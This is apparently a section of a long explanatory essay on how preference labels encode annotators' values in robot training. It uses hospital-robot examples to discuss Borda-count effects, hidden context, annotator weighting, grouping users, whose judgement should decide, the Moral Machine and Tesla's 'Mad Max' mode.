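In the experiments, a standard method that ignored how carefully the player acted learned from 10,000 simulated rounds where the cliff was, but greatly underestimated how bad falling would be. A method that accounted for care learned from just 100 simulated rounds that a fall was catastrophic. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the standard method also learned in a different way and from a version of the game without random slips. One of the two researchers then played ten rounds, holding down a key for longer to take more care. The software again learned that a fall was very bad, though its estimates for the rest of the grid were erratic.

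This idea is promising but has had very little testing. The only human player had helped invent the method, and he pressed a key to show how careful he was being. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that software might infer care from the speed of people's actions, which would be much harder. An operator might slow down near a patient because she could fall, because the camera has frozen or because he is afraid of being blamed. Choosing among those explanations requires another normative assumption.

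For the hospital, an operator's care could still show how serious a mistake would be, which labels don't. An annotator's choice records that waiting was better than passing, but not whether passing would have been slightly rude or might have broken someone's hip. An operator who slows sharply whenever he sees a walking frame gives the engineers a clue about which it was, but only if he knows about the danger. If nobody has told him that a patient fell last week, he may pass her at full speed, and software that uses care to detect danger would learn that she is safe to pass.

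## How do preference data carry the values of the people who supplied them?

A preference label records which clip somebody chose, but not how much the choice mattered to them. This does little harm when the labellers want roughly the same thing. When they want different things, training still has to produce a single behaviour, which depends on how many labellers wanted each thing and which clips they compared.

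### Six people who want speed and four who want care

Suppose ten people compare a fast hospital robot with a careful one, and that we somehow know how much each person would benefit from meeting either robot in the corridor. Six of them are steady on their feet and mainly want to get past. The other four are unsteady. With invented figures, the benefits look like this:

| | Fast robot | Careful robot |
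|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each of the six | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit to each of the four | 0 | 3 |
| Average benefit | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Share of labels | 60% | 40% |

If everyone picks the robot that is better for them, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the fast robot higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A robot that maximises this score will always be fast, although the careful robot would do twice as much good on average. Raising the benefit to the four unsteady people from 3 to 300 would not change any of the labels.

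The result in this example depended on how many people from each group the recruiter chose. Nobody made a mistake, and the engineers never decided that the six mattered more. If the recruiter had replaced two of the six with two more unsteady people, the careful robot would have led by 0.41.

If people sometimes choose wrongly, their labels can carry some information about how strong their preferences are, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with that person's own benefits as the scores. The six people who prefer the fast robot then pick it 73% of the time, and the four who prefer the careful robot pick it 95% of the time, so the careful robot gets 54% of the labels.

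This is a weak safeguard. Raising the benefit to the four from 3 to 300 would lift the careful robot's share only to 56%, because the four already choose it nearly every time. The safeguard also works only while the six are making mistakes. If the six learned to spot the faster robot every time, it would lead again with 62% of the labels, so improving the annotators' accuracy would result in a worse robot.

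### Hidden context and the Borda count

Whether each person is steady affects the labels but is missing from the data, so it is hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) also applies the term to the criterion an annotator used and to lapses of attention.

The paper's example is an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly better for most customers but much worse for the students who need the money.

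Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what ordinary preference learning does with labels like these. If there are enough labels, and annotators compare every pair of options equally often, the reward model ranks the options by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each option on the list:

BC(a) = [P(a over b₁) + P(a over b₂) + … + P(a over bₙ)] / n

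Here n is the number of options, and comparing an option with itself counts as one half. With only two options, the one that more people prefer always has the higher count. With three, it may not. The following case uses the numbers from the paper's proof, applied to the corridor:

| Behaviour | Benefit to six people | Benefit to three people | Benefit to one person | Average benefit | Borda count |
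|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass briskly | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Pass slowly | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Six people out of ten prefer the brisk pass to either alternative, and it also has the highest average benefit. But nine out of ten prefer the slow pass to waiting, which lifts its count above that of the brisk pass:

- Pass briskly: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.57
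- Pass slowly: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these labels gives the slow pass a score about 0.15 higher, so the robot learns to pass slowly. This time the people who wanted speed don't get it, although they are the majority and have the most to gain.

The result also depends on which clips annotators compare and how often. If they had never seen the robot wait, the brisk pass would have led by 0.41. If they had seen it wait but had compared the brisk and slow passes five times as often as the other pairs, the brisk pass would have led by about 0.26. Annotators rarely compare all pairs equally often, because engineers often let software choose the pairs whose outcomes it predicts with the least certainty, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Engineers trying to save labelling time can therefore change which behaviour wins without meaning to.

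A Borda count in effect averages each behaviour's place in people's individual rankings. However much a behaviour benefits someone, it can rank no higher than first for that person. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be good or bad. It fails the low-income students, but it also stops a few people with extreme preferences from overruling everyone else.

The difference doesn't matter if people's reactions to each option vary around the average in the same random way. The paper shows that preference learning then ranks options by average benefit. Ten raters with slightly different ideas of a smooth movement may come close to meeting this condition, but four people who all need more room do not.

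### What comparisons cannot reveal

An engineer might hope to recover the average benefit with cleverer software. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always do this from comparisons alone. Their proof works for two hospital wards where patients compare a robot that waits with one that passes:

| | Effect of waiting on half the patients | Effect on the other half | Average effect |
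|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | Gain 3 | Lose 1 | Gain 1 |
| Ward 2 | Gain 1 | Lose 3 | Lose 1 |

If the aim is the greatest average benefit, the robot should wait on Ward 1 and pass on Ward 2. But on each ward, exactly half the labels favour waiting. The software therefore receives the same data from both wards and has to give the same answer for each, and collecting more labels would not help.

The hospital would need another kind of evidence, such as ratings of how much each patient minds. Averaging accurate ratings recovers the average benefit, but a 3 from one patient may not mean the same as a 3 from another, and this is hard to check.

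People can also exploit the way software combines their labels by lying about their preferences. In the three-behaviour example, suppose two of the six who want a brisk pass falsely say they prefer waiting to the slow pass. The count for the slow pass falls to (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.53, and the brisk pass wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw this warning from voting research, where the weakness is well known. A paid annotator has little reason to lie, but porters who know their labels will train the robot on their own ward might do so.

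### How much do people differ about robots?

Whose preferences a robot learns matters more if people disagree about what it should do, and a small study of household tasks suggests that they do. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 about what a home robot should do in particular situations. In one situation, a robot helping with a meal is about to pour oil into a pan on the stove. It could carry on, do it later, remind the person to do it, or leave the task alone. Each person answered for 74 to 85 tasks.

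The average agreement between two of them, corrected for chance with a measure called Cohen's kappa, was only 0.23. If two people would match on 40% of tasks by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.23 means that they match on about 54%:

0.40 + (0.60 × 0.23) ≈ 0.54

The reasons people gave were sensible but hard to reconcile. One said the robot should never operate the stove because of the risk of fire. One trusted it to follow a recipe for cake batter, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do the mixing. Somebody else was happy for the robot to fold laundry, but not next to them in a cramped closet. Patel and Chernova estimate that capturing one person's wishes would have taken an average of 76.5 rules for every 100 situations.

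These figures come from only five people, who could skip tasks or add their own. The study covered whether and when the robot should do something, not how it should move. Two people who disagree about letting a robot near the stove might agree about how it should carry a knife, so disagreement about rollouts could well be smaller.

An interview also can't show whether a difference between people is lasting or passing. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the study of everyday scenes described earlier. From 20 people, they chose the ten whose answers differed most on a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality, trust in robots and similar matters. All ten judged the same 1,800 scenes, and 20 scenes came up twice without warning. If two people disagree about a scene and each gives the same answer the second time, they probably want different things.

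Zhang and colleagues report substantial variation between the ten people. They deliberately chose people who were unlike one another, so this probably overstates how much ordinary volunteers would differ. Twenty repeats also give only a rough estimate of each person's consistency. Someone who would repeat their answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily do so anywhere from 12 to 19 times out of 20.

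The researchers then had AI models predict what each person had chosen. One of the stronger models, Qwen3.5-27B, was at first given no information about the individuals. Its predictions scored 72 out of 100 for the person it matched best and 56 for the worst. A robot built around these predictions would suit some people much better than others. Part of the gap may arise because a person who accepts several options is easier to match than one who insists on a single option.

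Giving the model information from the questionnaire raised its overall score from 64 to 74. This gain probably overstates the value of this information, because Zhang and colleagues report the best-performing selection of personal details for each participant, and choosing the best of several attempts makes any method look better.

### Group differences

A company can't interview everyone, so it would help if it could predict people's views from their age, job or background. Some views do appear to differ by group. Drivers and non-drivers in the British workshops wanted somewhat different things from automated cars, and nurses and administrators in Tacoma had different complaints about the same delivery robots. In Craig and Nojoumian's survey, women wanted a more cautious self-driving car than men.

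Differences like that affect a panel's average preference even when everyone on it answers honestly. On the survey's scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive), its averages for men and women imply that a panel of nine men and one woman would ask for about 0.43, and a panel of nine women and one man for about 0.35. The gap is modest, but a company that recruited mostly men would make every car slightly more aggressive than one that recruited mostly women.

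In the Danish surgery experiment, volunteers with healthcare training came no closer to the surgeons' scores than the other volunteers did. Occupation can therefore be a poor guide to a person's judgement, and a hospital that chose its annotators by job title might not get the judgement it expected.

The studies by Patel and Chernova and by Zhang and colleagues can't show how much culture or disability matters. The questionnaire in the study of everyday scenes covers where participants have lived long term, but it measures more traits than there were participants, and the researchers chose participants to differ in as many ways as possible. If the person who most wanted quiet robots was also the oldest, the least trusting and the only one from a particular region, nobody could tell which of those traits explained the preference.

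A proper comparison would need far more people. Suppose that 60% of people who use walking frames want the robot to wait, compared with 40% of everyone else. Researchers would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The hospital would have to recruit people who use walking frames specifically, because a representative panel would include too few. If 2% of the population used walking frames, a random panel of 100 would include about two people who did, and would have a 13% chance of including none.

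Even then, the group's average would be a poor predictor of what any one member wanted. All five of Patel and Chernova's interviewees were older adults, yet they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. A robot with a setting for "older users" would have got many of their wishes wrong.

### Detecting disagreement in the labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each option a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the labels. In the corridor example with three behaviours, the brisk pass beats each alternative by six votes to four, while the slow pass beats waiting by nine to one. No set of single scores reproduces that pattern, but a wide range for the brisk pass comes closer because it represents a behaviour that some people love and others dislike.

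The paper's experiments use computer-generated data and chatbot data, not robot data. In the chatbot test, half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the reward model's training data didn't indicate which criterion each label used. The researchers calculated r², the share of variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for the mixture. The drop showed that the data contained a hidden disagreement, but not what it was about.

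They then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 25% of tests designed to provoke this. With this rule, the rate fell to 20% or 13%, depending on the version, and the model's judgements of helpfulness were only slightly less accurate.

A hospital robot that followed the same rule would tend to avoid behaviour that anyone strongly disliked. In the three-behaviour example, it would wait for everybody because waiting gives each person at least 2, even though nine out of ten people would prefer it to pass slowly. In the first example, the rule would not favour either the fast robot or the careful one, since both leave somebody with nothing.

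### Recording who gave each label

Engineers can learn more if they record which labels came from the same person. How they ask the question also matters. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) studied language models, but their mathematics may also apply to robots. They show that if each person makes one choice between two options, data from even an unlimited number of people won't show what kinds of preference exist among them. A 60% vote for the fast robot could come from six people who always want speed and four who never do, or from ten people who would each choose speed 60% of the time.

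Asking each person to choose once among three options is enough to tell such cases apart, provided people's preferences fit a fairly simple model. If this holds for robots, a hospital could learn more about how its patients differ just by adding a third clip to each question.

### Weighting people by reliability

Once the labels carry names, engineers can give some people more weight than others. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, work out each person's weight from how their labels vary with everyone else's, without needing to know any correct answers. For each pair of rollouts, A and B, the combined label is then:

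label = sign(v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₘfₘ)

Each f is +1 if that person chose A and −1 if they chose B, and v is the person's weight. The label is A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. (The weights are the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the labels.)

Weighting people's choices produced more accurate labels than a majority vote in about 90% of simulated crowds. The crowds had 7, 11 or 15 people, most of whom chose wrongly 15% to 40% of the time. The improvement was mostly between zero and four percentage points. Weighting is useful if the people with low weights are careless.

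But the method assumes that most of the crowd share one goal, and it has no information about why the rest disagree. In another test, 11 simulated people wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups at about zero, with the four below it. A negative weight reverses a vote. In the fast-or-careful example, suppose the six always choose the fast robot and the four always choose the careful one. The formula gives all ten people weights of the same size, positive for the six and negative for the four. Each vote for the careful robot then counts as a vote for the fast one, so a six-to-four split becomes ten to nil for the fast robot.

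That extreme case follows from the formula, but Chhan and colleagues did not observe it. A milder case may be more common. A patient who agrees with the majority on half the pairs would get a weight near zero, the same as someone tossing a coin, even if she had a good reason for each label.

Chhan and colleagues present the weights as a way to find minorities, a use that could do a lot of good. In their simulated crowd of 150 people, 40 wanted high jumps. The software used these weights to sort people into two groups, then combined the labels within each group. The combined labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

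The method could tell the groups apart only while they disagreed about the clips. After more training, the robot could move forward and jump high at the same time, so both groups preferred the same rollouts and the weights no longer separated them. That behaviour satisfies both groups, but the engineers would have no warning of what might happen where the robot can't do both. The method also needs every person to label every pair, which is easy with simulated people but expensive with real ones.

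### A few robots instead of one

Engineers who find several groups could train a separate policy for each. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, describe a system that does this for a fixed number of groups. Each user marks a few rollouts as good or bad, and the software then works in four steps:

1. It learns a compact description of the robot's movements from everybody's rollouts, ignoring the labels.
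2. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels.
3. It refits each group's reward model to its members' labels, with a small weight on everyone else's so that a tiny group doesn't depend on a handful of labels.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the groups settle, then trains one policy for each group.

The assignment can go wrong when a user has given few labels. Suppose a patient labels five rollouts. The careful group's reward model gave each of her answers an 80% chance, and the fast group's gave each a 60% chance. If she was equally likely to belong to either group beforehand, the probability that she belongs with the careful group is:

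0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.6⁵) ≈ 0.81

That leaves about a one in five chance of giving her the wrong robot. After 20 labels in the same pattern, the chance would be well below 1%.

Whoever deploys the robot chooses the number of groups. Kim and colleagues favour a small number because every policy has to be tested. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and repeating that for each wearer would be a heavy burden. In four simulated movement tasks with few and unreliable labels, the group policies did better than a single shared policy on three measures of benefit across users. They even did better than a separate policy for each user, probably because pooling similar people's labels cancels out some of their mistakes.

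Dividing people into a small number of groups still leaves some out. If three of the four unsteady people need more room and the fourth mainly hates the noise of the motor, a system with two groups would give all four the behaviour that suits the three. The approach also suits an exoskeleton, which has one wearer at a time, better than a robot in a corridor. A delivery robot may encounter a hurried visitor and an unsteady patient together, and it can only drive in one way. It would also have to identify each person's group, either by guessing from their appearance or by keeping a record of their preferences.

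### Asking people for their reasons

Some disagreements disappear when people answer more specific questions. All ten people in the fast-or-careful example could agree about which robot is faster and which is more careful, so they would give unanimous labels if asked about each criterion separately, as in the method by Torne and colleagues. They would still disagree about how much care is worth giving up for speed.

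The reward model takes the criterion as text, so it can score the same rollout for both speed and carefulness. The robot then learns what rollouts with different combinations of scores look like, and the person running it can ask for a particular combination without retraining. For example, a hospital could ask for more care on the wards and more speed in the basement.

This makes the trade-off visible, but the annotators no longer decide it. Developers choose which criteria to train on, either by hand or with software that merges similar phrases, and someone later sets the target for each. Somebody would have to ask the six and the four separately for them to have a say in how much care should count.

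Patel and Chernova also trained their software on people's reasons, such as that an object is fragile or a chore is dull. After 40 answers from one person, it predicted that person's wishes for new tasks correctly 71% of the time, compared with 64% when it wasn't trained on the reasons. On 9% of tasks, it would have gone ahead with something the person wanted to do themselves or not have done at all.

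Some of the remaining errors came from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that the software used to score how well each reason applied to a new task. None of the five householders had chosen GPT-4, and its scores sometimes differed from their views. For example, it treated a cooking pot as something that involves an open flame. Accuracy rose to 89% when the researchers corrected the scores using the householders' own explanations for the test tasks, but a robot facing a new chore would not have those explanations.

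## Whose judgement should decide when the people concerned disagree?

A hospital that asked patients, porters and visitors separately about its delivery robot would learn where they disagree, but it would still have to choose whose view to follow. The choice depends partly on why it asked them. A porter's opinion on whether the robot could have stopped in time is useful if he is likely to be right. A patient's opinion on how close the robot should come also matters because it passes her, even if she knows nothing about robots.

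### Three reasons to follow an annotator's judgement

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that annotators can play. The paper is about language models, but the distinctions apply to robots with few changes.

In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. If the designers want the robot to wait for anyone with a walking frame, a good annotator picks the rollouts they would have picked. A designer who disagrees with a label can change it.

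In the evidence model, annotators know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether the robot had room to stop, or a community's opinion, such as whether patients on this ward find it rude when the robot passes half a metre away. Ignoring good evidence is a mistake, so designers need a reason beyond their own preference to overrule it.

In the authority model, annotators act as representatives, a "mini-legislature", and their choice gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it unwise. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have this authority. He argues that a group can have it if the group is a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed, at least implicitly, to accept its decisions.

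Each model calls for a different labelling project. For the corridor robot, Coyne's recommendations would work out roughly like this:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers do | People with relevant expertise, such as operators | A representative sample of the ward | A random, representative sample of those affected |
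| What to ask | "Which rollout fits our policy?" | "Could the robot have stopped if she had stumbled?" | "Would most patients here accept this pass?" | "Should the robot be allowed to pass like this?" |
| How to check | Compare with the designers' labels and with other annotators | Compare with other annotators | Don't expect agreement | Don't expect agreement |
| How to combine | Majority answer | Majority answer | Keep the percentages | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

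Keeping the percentages would also mean changing how the robot uses its scores, because a robot that picks the highest-scoring action will behave the same way every time, even when the vote was divided.

Some of the robot projects described earlier mix these models. Jangir and colleagues called their online workers everyday end-users, which suggests an interest in what the public thinks. But their quiz turned away people who disagreed too often with the researchers, which is how to recruit people for extension. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat. Wang and colleagues were more consistent, because they asked three annotators to apply the researchers' own four fixed criteria and collected judgements made by that standard.

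Vague instructions can also lead annotators to answer different questions. If a company asks only which rollout is better, one annotator may guess at company policy, another may give her own opinion, and a third may try to speak for patients. Coyne calls this mixture fragmentation and suspects that it partly explains why chatbot annotators often disagree.

He is most worried about misattribution, in which a company says its labelling follows one model but runs it on another. A robot maker could announce that the public had taught its robot to pass at half a metre, after dropping everyone who objected. The public would then seem partly responsible for an injury, although the company had kept control throughout.

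A project can combine authority with evidence but not with extension, because picking people for their agreement with the company removes the independence that gave them standing. Coyne borrows the example of a jury, whose verdict we accept both because the court chose the jurors at random and because they are fairly good at finding the truth. A hospital could do something similar by picking patients at random and showing them brake tests and fall records before they decide.

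Which model fits depends on the question. Coyne recommends evidence where there is a fact to find, and evidence about a community's views where those views are the standard. Where reasonable people still disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, the designers and the public both have a possible claim to decide. He would let designers choose a chatbot's tone, partly because it is their product. That argument is weaker for a robot, because its manners affect everyone in the corridor, while a chatbot's tone affects only its users.

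### What each group can claim

Operators know most about what the robot can do, and they often take the blame when it does harm. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for a machine they had no power to control. This gives them a good claim to stop the robot or slow it down, but a much weaker claim to increase the risks it poses, because someone else would be injured in a collision, even though the operator may be willing to take responsibility for it.

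The best argument for letting users decide is that the robot is working on their body or in their home. If a robot washes a man with a sore shoulder, he knows which movements hurt. A householder can arrange her own kitchen badly without anyone's approval, and having a robot there doesn't obviously change that. But few robots affect only their users. A robot making a delivery to a patient in bed, for example, may affect people it passes three floors away.

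Bystanders run a risk they didn't agree to and often get nothing in return. A passenger who dislikes automated cars can choose not to ride in one, but a pedestrian would have to avoid the street. Bystanders' claim to a say is therefore strongest where someone could be injured. But they can't each have a veto. If one person in 20 would refuse to let the robot pass, and it meets 20 people on every trip, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the robot would fail to finish almost two trips in three. Nobody knows in advance who the bystanders will be either, so in practice they need representatives. Representatives don't always come forward. The British government's call for evidence on automated vehicles drew no reply from any disability group.

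The public's claim rests on legitimacy. Governments normally decide how people share streets, and those who lose a fair vote have some reason to accept the result. Coyne notes that this reason is stronger when people vote on many issues and so have other chances to win. People who use walking frames might be outnumbered in every vote on a robot's behaviour. Most voters would also never meet the robot.

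Developers can argue that they should decide because somebody has to be responsible for the product. If they hand decisions to annotators, they may later blame the annotators for any harm, and Coyne accepts that it may be better to keep responsibility with the company. But a company can be responsible for its product without deciding how much risk other people should run, just as carmakers are responsible for their brakes but don't set speed limits.

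Americans seem to share this doubt about developers. In a 2023 survey of 1,000 people, *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, researchers described three imaginary systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. They asked how each should get its instructions, and how far people would trust it if it got them that way. From most to least popular overall, the options were:

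1. Consider many possible outcomes and do what the AI believes is best for society.
2. Ask a wide range of people what they prefer, or do what the users would do if they had a very long time to think. (These two were about equally popular.)
3. Follow the users' own values.
4. Do whatever the company that made it wants.

Following the users' values was popular for the assistant and the robot, but not for the government adviser. That fits the idea that users have less claim to decide as a system affects more people besides them. The survey is only indirect evidence about ordinary robots, because its robot was much smarter than humans and might be asked to start a company or build a suspension bridge. The options did not include following the law or asking the people most at risk.

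The most popular answer is also hard to interpret, since few people would object to the best outcome for society. The team's first survey, *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2022), found that people generally liked settling moral disputes by democracy or some other reflective process. On average, participants expected every one of these processes to end up at the view they already held. They were also less confident that the processes would produce good policies if AIs rather than humans carried them out, which is odd if people really want an AI to work out what is best for society.

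### Approving of one car and wanting another

Asking the public doesn't always produce a single answer, even from one person. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys about an automated car that must either kill pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The American participants mostly approved of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save more people, but mostly didn't want to buy one.

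| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative to save more people? | Median of 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
| How likely are you to buy a car if the government requires it to minimise casualties? | Median of 21 out of 100, against 59 without the rule |

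In another of the surveys, 267 people divided 100 points between ways of programming a car. The median score for a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people was 50 for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

The participants gave moral judgements in one question and answered as customers in the next. A carmaker that followed their answers as customers would build the car that protects its passengers, which a regulator that followed their moral judgements would ban. So a company that says it follows "people's preferences" also has to say what role it asked people to answer in, such as customer or moral judge.

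A law could in principle make everyone buy the car they approve of. Participants were unenthusiastic, although they were readier to see the law require such a sacrifice of software than of a human driver. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that a rule might cost lives by putting buyers off. Suppose automated cars that protect their passengers would prevent 900 of every 1,000 road deaths if everyone used them, and cars that minimise casualties would prevent 910. If the rule reduced use by much more than 1%, it would cost more lives than it saved. (These figures are invented, but dilemmas like this one are rare, so the real gain from the rule is probably small too.)

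The surveys paid people 25 cents each and did not use a representative sample. They also date from 2015, and the researchers said that opinion on such a new subject might change. The scenarios treated outcomes as certain, which they aren't in real driving. Cars routinely face choices such as whether to move 30 centimetres away from a cyclist and towards oncoming traffic, which transfers a tiny amount of risk from the cyclist to the car's passenger.

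### From millions of votes to one rule

Rahwan and others went on to build the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. The project published its main results in 2018. An earlier paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), used the 18,254,285 comparisons collected by then from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. It estimated a separate set of priorities for every voter, so that software could combine them and choose for the car.

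The large number of voters doesn't give them authority in Coyne's sense. They chose to visit a website, nobody selected them to represent road users, and they had no special expertise about crashes. The data are evidence of what the site's visitors think, which is a weak basis for deciding whom a car should hit.

Some critics doubt that answers like these reflect what people would do or accept in reality. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) advises against drawing early conclusions from surveys of this kind. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, by Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), offers some evidence on the other side, since people steering a virtual car mostly spared the larger number. But they knew nobody would get hurt, and a record of what drivers do wouldn't show that cars should copy them.

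Researchers proposed combining the voters' priorities by averaging them. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that a minority then wins less than its share of the disputes, even if every answer is sincere and well informed.

In their model, each person attaches a weight to every feature of an outcome, such as the number of pedestrians hit. We can picture the weights as an arrow and the difference between two groups as the angle φ between their arrows. If possible outcomes vary evenly in all directions, the groups disagree about φ/180 of the choices. Averaging the weights gives a new arrow at an angle ψ from the majority's. From these definitions, a minority that makes up a share α of the population wins ψ/φ of the disputes, where:

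tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

| Angle between the groups | Choices they disagree about | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% | 18% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 6% |

The minority does worst when the groups differ most, which is when it most needs a say.

Exaggeration makes things worse for the minority. With a 40% minority and an angle of 90°, the majority can report an arrow turned 42° further away from the minority's. The average then points exactly where the majority wanted, and the minority wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group can gain by changing its own report. Their model has only two groups, each unanimous and able to act together. A million strangers on a website couldn't coordinate like that, but an association of car owners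 might.

Using the median instead of the average can remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it can also leave a minority with no influence. Suppose ten people say how far the hospital robot should stay from them. Six want 0.5 metres and four, who are unsteady, want 1.5. The average is 0.9 metres, but the four can raise it to 1.5 by claiming to want 3. The median stays at 0.5 metres whatever the four say, so they gain nothing by exaggerating, but their real preference for more space has no effect either.

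Under a random dictatorship, software picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Four people in ten who agree would get their way 40% of the time on average. Nobody has a reason to lie about what they want, whereas the Borda count, which ordinary preference training approximates, is open to tactical voting. But a robot that picked a new person at every encounter would be unpredictable, which is dangerous in itself. If it picked once and kept the result, one person would decide for everybody.

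Feffer and colleagues prefer that people discuss the problem before they vote. That seems sensible for a ward, where ten people might well agree that the robot should slow down near walking frames and move faster elsewhere. Averaging their answers about a single distance could not produce that compromise.

The rule for combining people's ratings can matter as much as the choice of people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained language models on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Training on one social group's ratings instead of another's changed the results by three to five percentage points. Keeping all the conflicting ratings reduced toxic answers by about 53% more than using the majority verdict. The study tested chatbots, not robots, and another AI model did most of the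 scoring. Still, engineers usually pick the rule, and few people outside their company would notice if they picked a different one.

### Letting owners choose an aggressive car

Carmakers can avoid combining preferences by letting each owner choose. In October 2025, Tesla added a mode called Mad Max to its driver-assistance software. In its release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry mode. Some drivers said on social media that the cars could exceed the speed limit in the new mode.

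The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, responded that it was asking Tesla for more information and that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with the software, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The investigation covers the software in general, so those figures don't show how safe the new mode is. By December, the number of complaints had risen to 62, Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene.

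Under the regulator's statement, the owner counts as the operator, who chooses the mode and is responsible for the result. That works best if owners behave like careful operators, but some don't. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, describes owners posting videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while the car drives.

Even a careful owner has no obvious right to choose how much risk a cyclist runs. Making the owner pay for a crash gives him a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give the cyclist any say beforehand. Tesla's mode also combines choices that should be separate. The owner should largely be free to decide whether the car accelerates briskly from a traffic light when the road ahead is clear, but not whether it exceeds the speed limit.

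The person in a robotaxi is only a passenger, and so is harder to blame. California deals with this by treating the company as the driver. Since 1 July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, as Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* explains. Before that, an officer who watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn could only tell the company about it. A company with repeated violations can now lose part of its fleet or its permission to operate.

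Tesla already faces this question in practice. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that, in October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected. If the claim is true, the passengers' wish to arrive sooner would not excuse the speeding.

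### Who decides how a feeding robot behaves?

A robot that feeds someone raises the opposite problem, because the main risk falls on the user. For example, a woman who can't lift her arms and is fed by a robot might want large bites at a brisk pace, because otherwise her food goes cold and her friends finish before her. Her carer might want small bites and long pauses, because she choked once and he had to deal with it.

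The Stanford slides use the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between non-nosy preferences, which are about a person's own life, and nosy preferences, which are about what other people do with theirs. Her wish for large bites is non-nosy, while his wish that she take small ones is nosy, even if he means it kindly.

The slides recommend respecting non-nosy preferences by default, and list three grounds for overriding someone:

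- The person's choice would seriously harm somebody else.
- The person formed the preference under bad conditions, such as exhaustion or manipulation.
- Many people's individual choices would add up to a shared problem.

Anyone who overrides a preference should explain why, document the harm and allow an appeal. The slides apply all this to academic reviewing, where a harsh review hurts the paper's author. At the dinner table, the person choosing is also the one who might choke, so none of the three grounds clearly applies.

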